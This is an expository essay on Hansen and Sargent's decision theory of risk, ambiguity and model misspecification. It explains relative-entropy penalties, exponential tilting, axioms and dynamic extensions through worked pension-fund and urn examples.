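# Lars Peter Hansen's decision theory of risk, ambiguity and misspecification

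## What problem is Hansen trying to solve?

Lars Peter Hansen's theory of risk, ambiguity and misspecification belongs to decision theory, the study of how a sensible person chooses under uncertainty. It concerns people who rely on probability models but have reason to think that every one of them is wrong somewhere. Hansen, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed most of the theory with Thomas Sargent, a macroeconomist at New York University. Sargent won the Nobel prize in economics in 2011 and Hansen in 2013. Hansen's prize recognised a statistical method for testing part of an economic model without specifying the rest. The work on uncertainty grew partly out of results from that method. Those results showed, as Hansen recalled in *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (Clement, 2015), that the standard models of the time could not account for how cautious investors in financial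 markets sometimes seem.

In expected utility theory, the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, a decision maker attaches a probability and a value (a "utility") to each outcome and picks the action with the highest average value. If she has several models, she also attaches a probability to each model and averages again across them. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, object that this procedure "imposes full confidence" in both sets of probabilities. They ask what a prudent person should do without that confidence. They look for a disciplined position between planning only for the best guess, which neglects bad cases that deserve some weight, and planning only for the worst case, which produces extreme policies that perform poorly in normal times.

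### Three kinds of uncertainty in one forecast

Suppose a pension fund's forecaster has three models of the economy (the numbers here are invented). Output grows by an average of 1% a year in the slow model, 2% in the middle model and 3% in the fast one. In each model, growth also includes a yearly shock drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The fund can buy a contract that costs 19 cents and pays a dollar if output shrinks next year. The stake is so small that the fund should buy if the chance that output shrinks is above 19%.

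*Risk* means not knowing the outcome but knowing its probabilities. Hansen's example is rolling dice. If the forecaster knew that the middle model was right, she would face only risk. The chance of a contraction would be 16%, and the fund would decline the contract.

*Ambiguity* means not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models. The chance of a contraction is 31% in the slow model and 7% in the fast one. If she puts a quarter of the weight on the slow model, half on the middle one and a quarter on the fast one, the average chance is 17%, and the fund still declines to buy. If she moves a quarter of the total weight from the middle model to the slow one, the average rises to 21%, and the fund should buy. The decision depends on which weights she uses, and she may have no good reason to prefer either set.

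*Misspecification* is the possibility that a model gives flawed probabilities in ways nobody has identified. All three models assume that shocks are normal and arrive independently each year, and all three may leave out something that drags on growth. Reweighting the models cannot remove a flaw they all share. If each overstated average growth by 0.4 percentage points, the corrected models would give a 23% chance of a contraction under the original weights, and the fund should have bought. The forecaster cannot make this correction in advance because she does not know what the flaw is.

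Hansen's Nobel essay, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (2014), describes the situation as a two-stage lottery. The first draw selects a model, and the second selects an outcome using that model's probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model is drawn, and risk is uncertainty about the outcome given that model. Misspecification is the worry that the lottery itself is a poor description. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) studies a case close to the growth example, in which an investor is unsure how large growth will be and how long good or bad spells will last.

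### The vocabulary

A *likelihood* is the set of probabilities that a model, with its parameters fixed, assigns to data and outcomes. In the example each of the three bell curves is a likelihood, and the parameter that separates them is average growth. A *prior* is the decision maker's subjective probabilities over models or parameter values, here the weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Writing θ for the parameter, x for the outcome, ℓ(x | θ) for the likelihood, π(θ) for the prior and U for utility, expected utility theory ranks an action by

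Σ_θ π(θ) [ Σ_x U(x) ℓ(x | θ) ].

The term in brackets is the action's average value if model θ is right, and the outer sum averages that value over the models. The bracketed term accounts for risk. Doubt about π is ambiguity, and doubt about ℓ is a concern about misspecification.

A *baseline* is the prior or model that the decision maker starts from but does not fully trust. The theory measures every alternative by its distance from the baseline, but includes no method for finding one. Hansen concedes this in the Nobel essay, where he states a preference for simple models with some basis in empirical work.

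The remaining two terms are *structured model* and *unstructured model*. A structured model is an explicitly formulated model in the set under consideration. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), which Hansen wrote with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, describes such models as having a substantive motivation or scientific underpinnings. An unstructured model is an alternative with no theory behind it, considered because it is statistically close to a structured one. The forecaster's three models are structured. The middle model with its growth rate lowered by 0.4 of a point is unstructured, and so are countless variants in which shocks cluster, are skewed towards losses, or change character from one decade to the next.

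It is hard to treat misspecification as ambiguity over a longer list of models, with every conceivable variant included and a prior over them all, because nobody has meaningful opinions about the relative odds of models that nobody has formulated. Hansen and Sargent add a mathematical objection. When the space of possible models has infinitely many dimensions, any prior must put all of its probability on what topologists call a meager set, which Hansen and Sargent describe as "arguably" a small part of the space. I think the practical objection is stronger, because a set can be small in the topologist's sense without being small in any sense that a forecaster would care about. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), by other theorists, makes the same distinction between ambiguity and misspecification. A decision maker facing ambiguity trusts that the correct model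 is somewhere in her set, while one who fears misspecification lacks that trust.

### Measuring the distance between models

If unstructured models are to count only when they lie close to a structured one, the theory needs a measure of closeness. Hansen and Sargent mostly use *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an alternative p and a baseline q it is

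D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The ratio p(x)/q(x) measures how much more probable the outcome x is under the alternative than under the baseline. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of that ratio when the alternative is true, so it measures the average evidence against the baseline from one observation. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

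Take a fair coin as the baseline and, as the alternative, a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails, so

D = 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.020 nats per toss.

Evidence from independent tosses adds up, so ten tosses supply about 0.2 nats on average. Six heads in ten tosses is only 1.2 times as probable under the biased coin as under the fair one, while sixty heads in a hundred is about 7.5 times as probable. With twenty tosses, an observer who always picks the coin under which the results are more probable is wrong 25% of the time when the coin is fair and 40% of the time when it is biased.

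The same arithmetic applies to the forecaster. Lowering the middle model's growth rate by 0.4 of a percentage point produces an alternative that lies 0.02 nats a year from the original, as hard to detect as the biased coin. If the alternative were true, thirty years of annual data would favour it by less than 2 to 1 on average, yet output would end up about 11% lower than the middle model predicts. The main reason to worry about misspecification is that errors that are hard to detect in the data can still be large enough to matter. Hansen (2022), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, explains that he uses a statistical divergence because it is small for models that are hard to tell apart using historical evidence.

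Relative entropy is infinite when the alternative gives positive probability to an event that the baseline rules out, so the method excludes every such alternative. It also depends on direction. Measured from the biased coin to the fair one, it is 0.0204 rather than 0.0201, but the difference is not always this small. Hansen and Sargent list other divergences that would work, and they favour relative entropy largely because it makes the later mathematics tractable.

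### Where the ideas came from

Statistical decision theory, one of the theory's three sources, supplied the likelihood and the prior. In work that began in 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald evaluated a decision rule by its average performance under each model separately, which required no weights on the models. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if she had a single prior and maximised expected utility. Savage had misgivings about applying this result. In 1957 he wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper that he would gladly adopt a mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, but "I despair of finding one". Bruno de Finetti, another leading advocate of subjective probability, thought that anyone who uses a prior should also check what happens when it changes within a reasonable neighbourhood.

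Economists working on ambiguity aversion started from a gap in Savage's account. Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that measurable risk is different in kind from uncertainty, and Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that Savage's framework could not represent the difference. In Ellsberg's best-known example, one urn has fifty red and fifty black balls, and another has a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior fits this preference, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such behaviour an axiomatic basis in 1989. Their decision maker holds a set of priors, scores each action by its lowest expected utility across the set, and takes the action with the highest score. A central axiom allows her to prefer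 randomising at known odds. If a fair coin picks the colour she bets on, her chance of winning from the unknown urn is exactly one half, whatever the mixture.

Robust control came from engineering. Control theorists design rules for steering a system over time. The simplest designs assume that the disturbances are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution, much like the shocks in the forecaster's three models. Starting in the 1970s, David Jacobson, Peter Whittle and others developed rules that still work when those assumptions fail, and relative entropy became prominent in this work.

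Hansen and Sargent were early advocates of rational expectations, the assumption that the people inside an economic model know the probabilities that the model implies. In the *Preface* to their online book, they explain that this assumption came to look odd once they thought of models as approximations, and they ask how rational agents are if they "doggedly believe in a wrong model". The investors inside the model have no doubts about it, even though an econometrician outside it admits to some. Whittle's work led Hansen and Sargent to give the investors doubts as well. They adapted robust control to economic systems in papers from 1995 onwards, applied it to data in 1999, and set out the approach at length in *Robustness* (2008).

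### Separating doubts about priors from doubts about likelihoods

The early robust-control work started from one model and studied how it might be wrong, while the ambiguity literature started from a set of priors and, in most versions, took the models as given. The later work covers both doubts about the models and doubts about the prior, and distinguishes between them. In the journal version of *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent found that the existing theory had not clearly separated the two. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini had proposed axioms in 2006 for a broad class of cautious preferences, citing Hansen and Sargent's control problem as motivation. But when the uncertain "state of the world" is the parameter of a statistical model, as it is for a working econometrician, those axioms describe doubt about the prior. Concern that the model's likelihood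 is wrong, which had motivated the control problem, needs a separate treatment.

In 2020, the econometrician Gary Chamberlain had taken a different approach. He agreed that priors and likelihoods are both open to doubt, but he merged them into a single predictive distribution and examined how that might be wrong. Merging them can hide the source of the doubt. The pension fund forecaster's 17% chance of a contraction might come from three models that she trusts but cannot rank, or from one model that she has chosen but doubts. A longer record of growth will help if her difficulty is ranking the models, but if they all share a defect, more data may only make her surer of the least bad one. Hansen and Sargent therefore let a decision maker express different degrees of confidence in her prior and in her likelihoods.

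### The text and its versions

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* exists as both a journal article and a book chapter. The article began as a University of Chicago working paper in 2022, and Hansen lectured on it in Oslo in June 2023. The *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published it online in October 2023 and in print in 2024, in volume 39, issue 6. The article covers the axioms in detail but only sketches how the theory extends to decisions over time.

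The chapter draws heavily on the article but puts the formulas ahead of the axioms and develops the dynamic case. It is currently chapter 10 of *Risk, Uncertainty and Value*, a book by Hansen, Sargent and Jaroslav Borovička. Twelve chapters of the book are online at QuantMFR's *Quant Macro Finance* site. The chapter was numbered 5 and 8 in earlier drafts, and the three were still revising the text in 2026. No publisher has announced a separate book titled *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*.

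## How does the theory turn doubt into a choice?

In Hansen's theory, a decision maker who doubts her probabilities imagines an opponent who changes them to her disadvantage but pays for every change. She then picks the action that holds up best. She need not believe that the world is hostile, because the opponent is only a device for finding out where a decision is fragile. The penalty parameter ξ₁ sets the price of changing the prior, and ξ₂ sets the price of changing a model's likelihood. (The journal article numbers the two the other way round.)

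### Doubt about the prior

Let Ū(θ) be the expected utility of an action if model θ is right. The opponent replaces the prior π(θ) with n(θ)π(θ), where n is never negative and the new probabilities still sum to one. The decision maker values the action at

min over n of Σ_θ Ū(θ) n(θ) π(θ) + ξ₁ Σ_θ n(θ) log n(θ) π(θ).

The first sum is expected utility under the altered prior. The second is the relative entropy of the altered prior from the baseline, and ξ₁ converts it into a penalty in units of utility. Economists use the term *variational preferences* for any ranking of this kind, in which a person minimises expected utility plus a penalty for departing from some probabilities. Penalties other than relative entropy are possible.

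The opponent adjusts n(θ) until a small further change would gain nothing. With a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, this requires

Ū(θ) + ξ₁ log n(θ) + ξ₁ + λ = 0 for every θ.

Since ξ₁ and λ are the same for every model, log n(θ) equals −Ū(θ)/ξ₁ plus a constant, and so

n*(θ) = exp[−Ū(θ)/ξ₁] / Σ_θ′ π(θ′) exp[−Ū(θ′)/ξ₁].

This is *exponential tilting*. A model gains weight if the action does badly under it, and the gain grows exponentially as utility falls. Putting n* back into the objective gives the value of the action:

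−ξ₁ log Σ_θ π(θ) exp[−Ū(θ)/ξ₁].

A larger ξ₁ penalizes changes to the prior more heavily, so the formula approaches ordinary expected utility as ξ₁ grows without limit. As ξ₁ shrinks towards zero, the penalty vanishes and the formula depends only on the worst model.

The pension fund from the previous section put weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on its slow, middle and fast models. Suppose it would lose $4 million if output shrank, measures utility in dollars, and sets ξ₁ at $1 million. Tilting moves the weights to roughly 40%, 44% and 15%, which raises the chance of a contraction from 17% to a worst-case 20.5%. The contract that pays a dollar after a contraction is now worth buying at its price of 19 cents. A second fund has the same models, baseline and ξ₁, but would gain $4 million from a contraction. For this fund, tilting favours the fast model, so its worst-case chance of a contraction is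 under 15% and it declines the contract.

The worst-case probabilities therefore depend on what the decision maker stands to lose and are not a forecast. The size of the stakes also matters, because doubling every gain and loss has the same effect on the choice as halving ξ₁.

### Selecting one of two models

Hansen and Sargent illustrate tilting with a statistician who must use data z to select one of two models. A correct choice is worth υ₁ if model 1 is true and υ₂ if model 2 is true, and a mistake is worth nothing. Her best rules compare the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log[ℓ(z | θ₂)/ℓ(z | θ₁)], with a threshold r and select model 1 when the ratio is no higher. Raising r makes her right more often when model 1 is true and less often when model 2 is. With full trust in her prior, she sets

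r = log(π₁/π₂) + log(υ₁/υ₂).

Start with equal utility weights and a threshold that makes her right 90% of the time when model 1 is true. This is the best threshold for someone whose prior is 0.68 on model 1 and 0.32 on model 2. If the log-likelihood ratio follows a normal distribution, these numbers imply that she is right only about 35% of the time when model 2 is true. An opponent would exploit that weakness. Once she allows for him, her threshold satisfies

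r = log(π₁/π₂) + log(υ₁/υ₂) − (ū₁ − ū₂)/ξ₁,

where ū₁ and ū₂ are her expected utilities under the two models. The last term lowers the threshold for as long as she does better under model 1. As ξ₁ falls to zero the gap between ū₁ and ū₂ has to close, and the worst-case prior moves from 0.68/0.32 to 0.5/0.5. At that point she is right about two-thirds of the time under either model.

If υ₂ is halved while the models and data stay the same, the threshold that was right 90% of the time under model 1 becomes the best one for a prior of 0.51/0.49, and as trust falls the worst case moves to 0.22/0.78. The opponent puts more weight on model 2, even though identifying it matters less, because her utility is low there. Even if she always identifies model 2 correctly, she earns at most half of what she can earn under model 1. To equalise the two expected utilities, she must be right about model 2 twice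 as often as about model 1, or roughly 86% against 43% of the time if the ratio is normal.

### Why the robust rule is also a Bayesian rule

So far the decision maker has moved first and the opponent has responded. Suppose instead that the opponent first commits to a prior and the decision maker responds with the best rule for it, as any Bayesian would. A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which both orders produce the same value and her response to his chosen prior is also the robust rule in the original game. The usual conditions are that the objective is suitably concave in her decision and that the set of available rules is convex. Letting her randomise between rules is one way to make the set convex.

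When the theorem applies, the robust rule is also the best rule for someone who fully believes the worst-case prior. If that prior gives every model some weight, the robust rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Such a rule would have a higher average utility under the worst-case prior, so the robust rule could not be the best one for that prior. Exponential tilting multiplies each weight by a positive number when utilities are finite and ξ₁ is above zero, so it never eliminates a model that the baseline includes.

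In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good proposed examining the worst-case prior and judging whether it is reasonable. Hansen and Sargent agree that people should inspect this prior, but they do not want anyone to adopt it as a confident belief. They expect inspection to be most useful in problems with many parameters, where researchers often choose priors for computational convenience and the opponent can find the parameters that matter to the decision.

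### Doubt about a likelihood

To introduce a flaw that all the models share, the opponent has to change the likelihood. Fix one model θ and let him replace ℓ(x | θ) with m(x)ℓ(x | θ), at a price of ξ₂ times the relative entropy. The same algebra gives

V(θ) = −ξ₂ log Σ_x ℓ(x | θ) exp[−U(x)/ξ₂].

Tilting now applies to the utility of each outcome instead of the average utility under each model. The decision maker needs no prior over the possible flaws, because the penalty alone limits those flaws.

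Hansen and Sargent work through two simple cases. In one, a consumer's utility is log consumption, which is normally distributed. Doubt lowers her valuation by (γσ)²/(2ξ₂), where σ is the standard deviation of the shock and γ is her exposure to it, so doubling the exposure quadruples the adjustment. In the other, a forecaster minimises squared errors under a normal distribution. The opponent widens the distribution without changing its mean, so the best forecast stays the same, which shows that doubt about a model does not always change a person's decision.

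With only one model, V(θ) ranks actions the same way as expected utility with the utility function −exp(−U/ξ₂). An observer who sees only the decision maker's choices in such a problem cannot tell whether she distrusts the model or dislikes risk more than U implies. The distinction matters when someone has to choose the size of ξ₂.

### Both doubts together

To allow for both doubts, the decision maker first computes V(θ) for every model and then uses it in place of Ū(θ) in the formula for doubt about the prior:

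−ξ₁ log Σ_θ π(θ) exp[−V(θ)/ξ₁].

In a variant of this method, the opponent may choose any prior from a fixed set without penalty and is penalized only for changing the likelihoods.

For the fund that stands to lose $4 million, the worst-case chance of a contraction is also the most it would pay, per dollar of cover, for a small contract. With ξ₁ at $1 million and ξ₂ at $10 million, the results are:

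| What the fund doubts | Worst-case chance of a contraction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3% |
| The prior only | 20.5% |
| The likelihoods only | 23.4% |
| Both | 27.8% |

### What the axioms justify

Axioms are conditions on a person's choices, and a representation theorem shows that anyone who meets them chooses as if she used a particular formula. The central axiom of expected utility is *independence*. If she prefers f to g, she must still prefer f after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option has known odds. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, whose 2006 axioms produce variational preferences, weakened the condition further. Replacing one known-odds option in the mixture with another must not reverse her choice, but changing the proportions may. Proportions matter because diluting an uncertain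 bet reduces the stakes, while the opponent's penalty for changing the probabilities stays the same.

None of these axioms refers to scientific models that a decision maker brings to the problem. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) starts from a given set Q of structured models and assigns her two preferences. Her *mental* preference contains only the rankings she can defend. It ranks f above g if f does at least as well under every model in Q, after allowing for each model's misspecification. This preference is usually incomplete, since f may do better under one climate model and g under another. Her *behavioural* preference is complete because she has to choose.

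Two axioms connect them. *Consistency* requires her choices to follow the mental preference wherever it gives a ranking. *Caution* requires her to take a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless the mental preference favours the uncertain one. Together with some conditions on how preferences respond to Q, they imply that she values an action at

min over p of { Σ_x U(x) p(x) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

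where c is a divergence that is zero only when p and q coincide. An unstructured model p can influence her choice, but the further it lies from the nearest structured model, the less it counts.

This gives fear of misspecification a justification separate from ambiguity aversion, which the earlier axioms did not do. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* also proves that the weaker form of independence is necessary. If the mental preference satisfied Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, the decision maker would take the worst case over Q and trust the models in it completely. The models still guide her choices when she fears they are misspecified. If c is relative entropy or a close relative, and every model in Q makes event A at least as likely as event B, she will still bet on A.

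The main theorem supports a formula that takes the worst case over the structured models, which is the limit of the two-penalty formula as ξ₁ goes to zero. Without the caution axiom, the remaining axioms also permit formulas that average over models. The two-penalty formula is one of these, but the axioms do not single it out, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci leave its full axiomatic treatment to later work. They do explain that when every model is wrong, the prior probability on a model can be read as the decision maker's belief that it is the best available approximation to the truth.

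### Chamberlain's single adjustment

In Gary Chamberlain's approach, the decision maker doubts only the merged predictive distribution. The two-penalty formula reduces to this approach when ξ₁ equals ξ₂, both penalties use relative entropy, and utility does not depend directly on the parameter. His approach is simpler to apply because she chooses only one penalty, and she can update her baseline by Bayes' rule as data arrive and then adjust a single forecast.

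The drawback of merging the two kinds of doubt is that Chamberlain's method gives the pension fund the same answer whether the 17.3% comes from three models or from one. If the fund trusts its likelihoods and sets ξ₁ at $1 million, separate penalties raise the figure to 20.5% with three models but leave it at 17.3% with one, because a single model has no weights to doubt. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) also treats doubt about the predictive distribution and doubt about the prior as separate problems. Hansen and Sargent find equal penalties too restrictive for many purposes, especially in continuous time. Chamberlain ended by recommending that researchers check sensitivity to both the likelihood and the prior, which narrows the disagreement.

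### Sims's criticism of minimax methods

Christopher Sims, who shared the 2011 Nobel prize with Sargent, objected to the whole approach early on. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he accepted that worst-case reasoning may describe how people behave but saw no reason to recommend it to a central bank. Such reasoning violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a comparison of two options should ignore the circumstances in which they give the same result. It can also expose a person to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

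Suppose a person betting on Ellsberg's unknown urn thinks that the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%. She holds one ticket that pays a dollar on red and another that pays a dollar on black. If she values each ticket separately by its worst case, each is worth 30 cents to her, so she would sell each for 40 cents. She would then have given up a certain dollar for 80 cents. If she valued the tickets together, she would refuse that trade.

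The Dutch book arises when she starts afresh with each choice. If she instead chooses one robust rule for the whole problem, that rule is also the best one for some single prior whenever the minimax theorem applies, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Whether she can stick to the rule as choices arrive one by one is a question of dynamic consistency. The sure-thing objection also depends on the form of the penalty. Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that adding the sure-thing principle to the axioms for variational preferences leaves relative entropy as the only possible penalty. A person with a single relative-entropy penalty therefore obeys the principle. With two unequal penalties, she can violate it in comparisons across outcomes, though not across models.

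Sims would still ask why she does not simply think harder about her prior. Part of the answer is in Savage's 1957 letter to Popper, where he conceded that people can extract precise probabilities from themselves in some situations but not in others.

His other complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the monetary policy studies he reviewed examined only small errors in the coefficients of approximate models. They ignored larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether deflation could escape the central bank's control. He feared that "the rhetoric of robustness" would draw attention away from these questions. Relative entropy does not remove this danger, because it excludes any deflationary spiral that the baseline model rules out. To consider such a spiral, a decision maker needs a better list of structured models.

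Sims did want to use minimax calculations to examine priors, and Kuester and Wieland (2005) used them this way in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*. They computed the minimax policy across four models that the European Central Bank used and found that it lowered expected performance only moderately. They then worked out which priors would justify the policy and found that these strongly favoured one model. A central banker can then consider whether she finds that model as credible as those priors imply.

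### Setting the penalties

The axioms do not determine which divergence to use or how large the penalties should be. Hansen and Sargent compare this with expected utility theory, whose axioms leave a person's degree of risk aversion open. But people have some sense of their own attitude to risk, whereas nobody has an intuition for the penalty parameter ξ₂. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) describes the difficulty of choosing its scale. A person who knew exactly what was wrong with a model would fix it, but allowing for every possible flaw may leave nothing useful to guide the decision.

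Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, based the choice of ξ₂ on how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the baseline. The decision maker picks a trial value of ξ₂ and computes the worst-case model. She then works out how often a statistical test, using as much data as she has, would mistake each model for the other. The average of the two error rates is the *detection error probability*. If it is close to one half, the data can hardly separate the two models, and the worst case deserves attention. If it is close to zero, past data would already have shown that the baseline was wrong if the worst case were true, so ξ₂ is too small. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, shows how to compute this probability exactly for several common models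 of consumption.

In the fund's middle model, a ξ₂ of $10 million raises the chance of a contraction from 16% to 22%. With thirty years of data, the detection error probability is 33%, so a 22% chance is reasonable to worry about. A ξ₂ of $2 million raises the chance to 58%, but the error probability falls below 1%. The method narrows the range of values for ξ₂, but somebody still has to decide which error rate is high enough.

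Detection helps less with ξ₁ in a one-period problem because history contains only one draw from the prior, the true model. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) extends the method to ambiguity about hidden states and parameters that a decision maker faces repeatedly.

Hansen and Sargent also suggest varying both penalties to see how the worst-case probabilities and the decision change. If the fund trusts its likelihoods, it buys the 19-cent contract once ξ₁ falls below about $1.9 million. If it trusts its prior, it buys once ξ₂ falls below about $33 million. At that value, the worst case raises the middle model's chance of a contraction by less than two percentage points, and a test on thirty years of data to tell the raised chance from the original would be wrong 45% of the time. The fund's refusal to buy therefore depends on more precision than its data can support.

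## What changes when decisions and learning unfold over time?

The pension fund in the earlier examples makes one decision, about a single year. If it decides every year, its imagined opponent can change the probabilities of every year's shock, and these changes may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theory therefore needs a way to describe and penalize alternative models of the whole future.

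### Alternative models as running likelihood ratios

Hansen and Sargent represent an alternative model by a likelihood ratio M_t, the probability of the data up to date t under the alternative divided by their probability under the baseline. M_t starts at one, and each new observation multiplies it by that observation's likelihood ratio given the earlier data. If the baseline is the forecaster's middle model, with average growth of 2%, and the alternative has average growth of 1.6%, a year of zero growth multiplies M_t by 1.20 and a year of 4% growth multiplies it by 0.80.

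If the baseline is right, the expected value of next year's M is this year's M, which makes M a *martingale*. To average a quantity under the alternative, the forecaster multiplies it by M and averages under the baseline. The martingale property keeps her forecasts at different dates consistent. Conversely, any positive martingale that starts at one defines an alternative model, so the opponent can choose among a vast number of models without anyone listing them.

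In continuous time with normally distributed shocks, the opponent can change only the average of each shock, not its size, because anyone watching continuously could measure the size exactly and would notice a change at once. If he shifts the average by U_t standard deviations, evidence against the baseline builds up at a rate of ½U_t². Lowering growth by 0.4 percentage points is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which gives the 0.02 nats a year computed earlier.

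To limit these alternatives, Hansen and Sargent add up the relative entropy of each year's probabilities and discount it at the same rate as utility:

Σ_t β^t E[ M_t D_t ],

where β is the discount factor and D_t is the relative entropy of next year's probabilities, given what has happened by year t. With β at 0.98, the permanent growth shortfall costs one nat in total. Without discounting, its cost would be infinite. A finite limit would then admit only departures that fade away and leave long-run averages unchanged, and the forecaster would have to ignore a lasting growth shortfall.

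### The recursion

Let u_t be this year's utility and V_t the value of the plan from this year onwards. With one model and a penalty of ξ₂ on relative entropy,

V_t = (1 − β) u_t − β ξ₂ log E_t[ exp(−V_{t+1}/ξ₂) ].

(The online chapter prints a plus sign before the second term, but the minimisation gives a minus.) The second term is the one-period formula for doubt about a likelihood, with the value of the whole future in place of a single year's utility. The opponent therefore concentrates on shocks with lasting effects. If utility is log consumption and β is 0.98, a shock that permanently lowers consumption reduces V fifty times as much as a shock of the same size that lasts a year, and the opponent shifts the permanent shock's average fifty times as far.

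The recursion also gives the decision maker *dynamic consistency*, which means that a plan she judges best today will still be best when she makes later choices. Each year's penalty depends only on that year's probabilities, so an opponent makes the same changes to them whether it chooses year by year or commits to every change at the start. The decision maker can solve the problem backwards from the future, as in ordinary dynamic programming.

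### What data can and cannot teach

A decision maker can learn about a parameter if it is the same every year. If the slow model is right, thirty years of data will favour it over the middle model by about 40 to 1 on average, and Bayes' rule will shift the fund's weights toward it. Hansen and Sargent treat misspecification as unlearnable, because next year's departure from the model may differ from any in the past. A long run of good forecasts does not rule out a new departure, so ξ₂ stays the same however much data the fund collects.

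Keeping ξ₂ constant is an assumption. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) instead assumes that an agent worries less about misspecification when a model has explained past observations well. In the long run, the agent may behave like an expected utility maximiser, a robust controller or someone who considers only the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes him dissatisfied with the model. A constant ξ₂ seems reasonable for an economy whose technology and institutions keep changing, but it is harder to defend for a stable process with a long record.

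The decision maker combines both doubts as in the one-period formula. The value of the future under each parameter is

R_t(θ) = −ξ₂ log E_t[ exp(−V_{t+1}/ξ₂) | θ ],

and the value of the plan, with weights π_t(θ) that Bayes' rule has updated from the baseline prior, is

V_t = (1 − β) u_t − β ξ₁ log Σ_θ π_t(θ) exp[−R_t(θ)/ξ₁].

The preferences this recursion represents differ from those of someone who solves the whole problem at the start. An opponent who chose a prior once would have to update it by Bayes' rule from then on. In the recursion, he tilts the weights again each year, and his choices over the years need not be consistent with any single prior.

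Hansen and Miao found that the two penalties also need different treatment as decisions become more frequent. Suppose an opponent who acts once a year would move even odds between two models to 60:40. If he acts weekly and ξ₁ stays the same, he moves them only to about 50.2:49.8. The models' weekly growth forecasts differ by 1/52 as much as their annual forecasts, but the penalty for changing the weights is the same. In continuous time, doubt about the prior would have no effect if ξ₁ stayed fixed. Hansen and Miao therefore shrink ξ₁ in proportion to the length of the period. They compare this with discounting, where a weekly discount factor is very close to one although the annual rate has not changed. Doubt about the likelihood needs no such adjustment, because the relative entropy of a shock's distribution shrinks along with the period.

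The two penalties therefore cannot be equal in continuous time. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that they reduce to a single relative-entropy penalty only when they are equal. So anyone who wants both doubts to matter in continuous time cannot use Chamberlain's single adjustment.

### When a set of models upsets a plan

A decision maker who takes the worst case over a set of priors, instead of penalizing departures from a baseline, may abandon her own plans. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Suppose she wins if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not, she is told so and must bet on red or black. Planning to bet on black gives her a two-thirds chance of winning whatever the mixture, because sixty of the ninety balls are black or yellow. Planning to bet on red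 could give her as little as a one-third chance, so she plans to bet on black. But once she learns that the ball is not yellow, her worst-case chance of winning is zero with black, since the urn may have no black balls, and one-third with red, so she switches to red.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to prevent such reversals. For each date and history, the decision maker specifies a set of probabilities for the next step only. She then admits every model she can build by picking one member from each set. Epstein and Schneider call the resulting set of models *rectangular*, and any other set can be enlarged until it is rectangular. Zengjing Chen and Epstein had worked out a continuous-time version in 2002.

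In the urn, enlarging the set means combining any possible chance of yellow with any possible chance that a ball which is not yellow is black. Yellow has no chance if all sixty unknown balls are black, and a ball that is not yellow cannot be black if all sixty are yellow. Combining these cases makes red certain, although she knows that only thirty of the ninety balls are red. Once she allows this combination, she plans from the start to bet on red and sticks to that plan. She is now consistent, but she has given up a guaranteed two-thirds chance of winning because of an urn she knows does not exist.

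Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, show that requiring a rectangular set does much more damage when relative entropy limits the set. Suppose the opponent may use up to 0.05 nats over two periods, and some event in the first period has a baseline probability of 2.5%. He can make that event almost impossible with about 0.025 nats. The rest of his allowance then permits any change to what follows the event, because relative entropy weights that change by the event's new, tiny probability. A rectangular set must also include models that combine the change with the event's original 2.5% probability. As a result, the set places no limit on what may follow any event with a baseline probability below 4.9%. After an event with a baseline probability of 10%, the limit is about thirteen times the original 0.05 nats.

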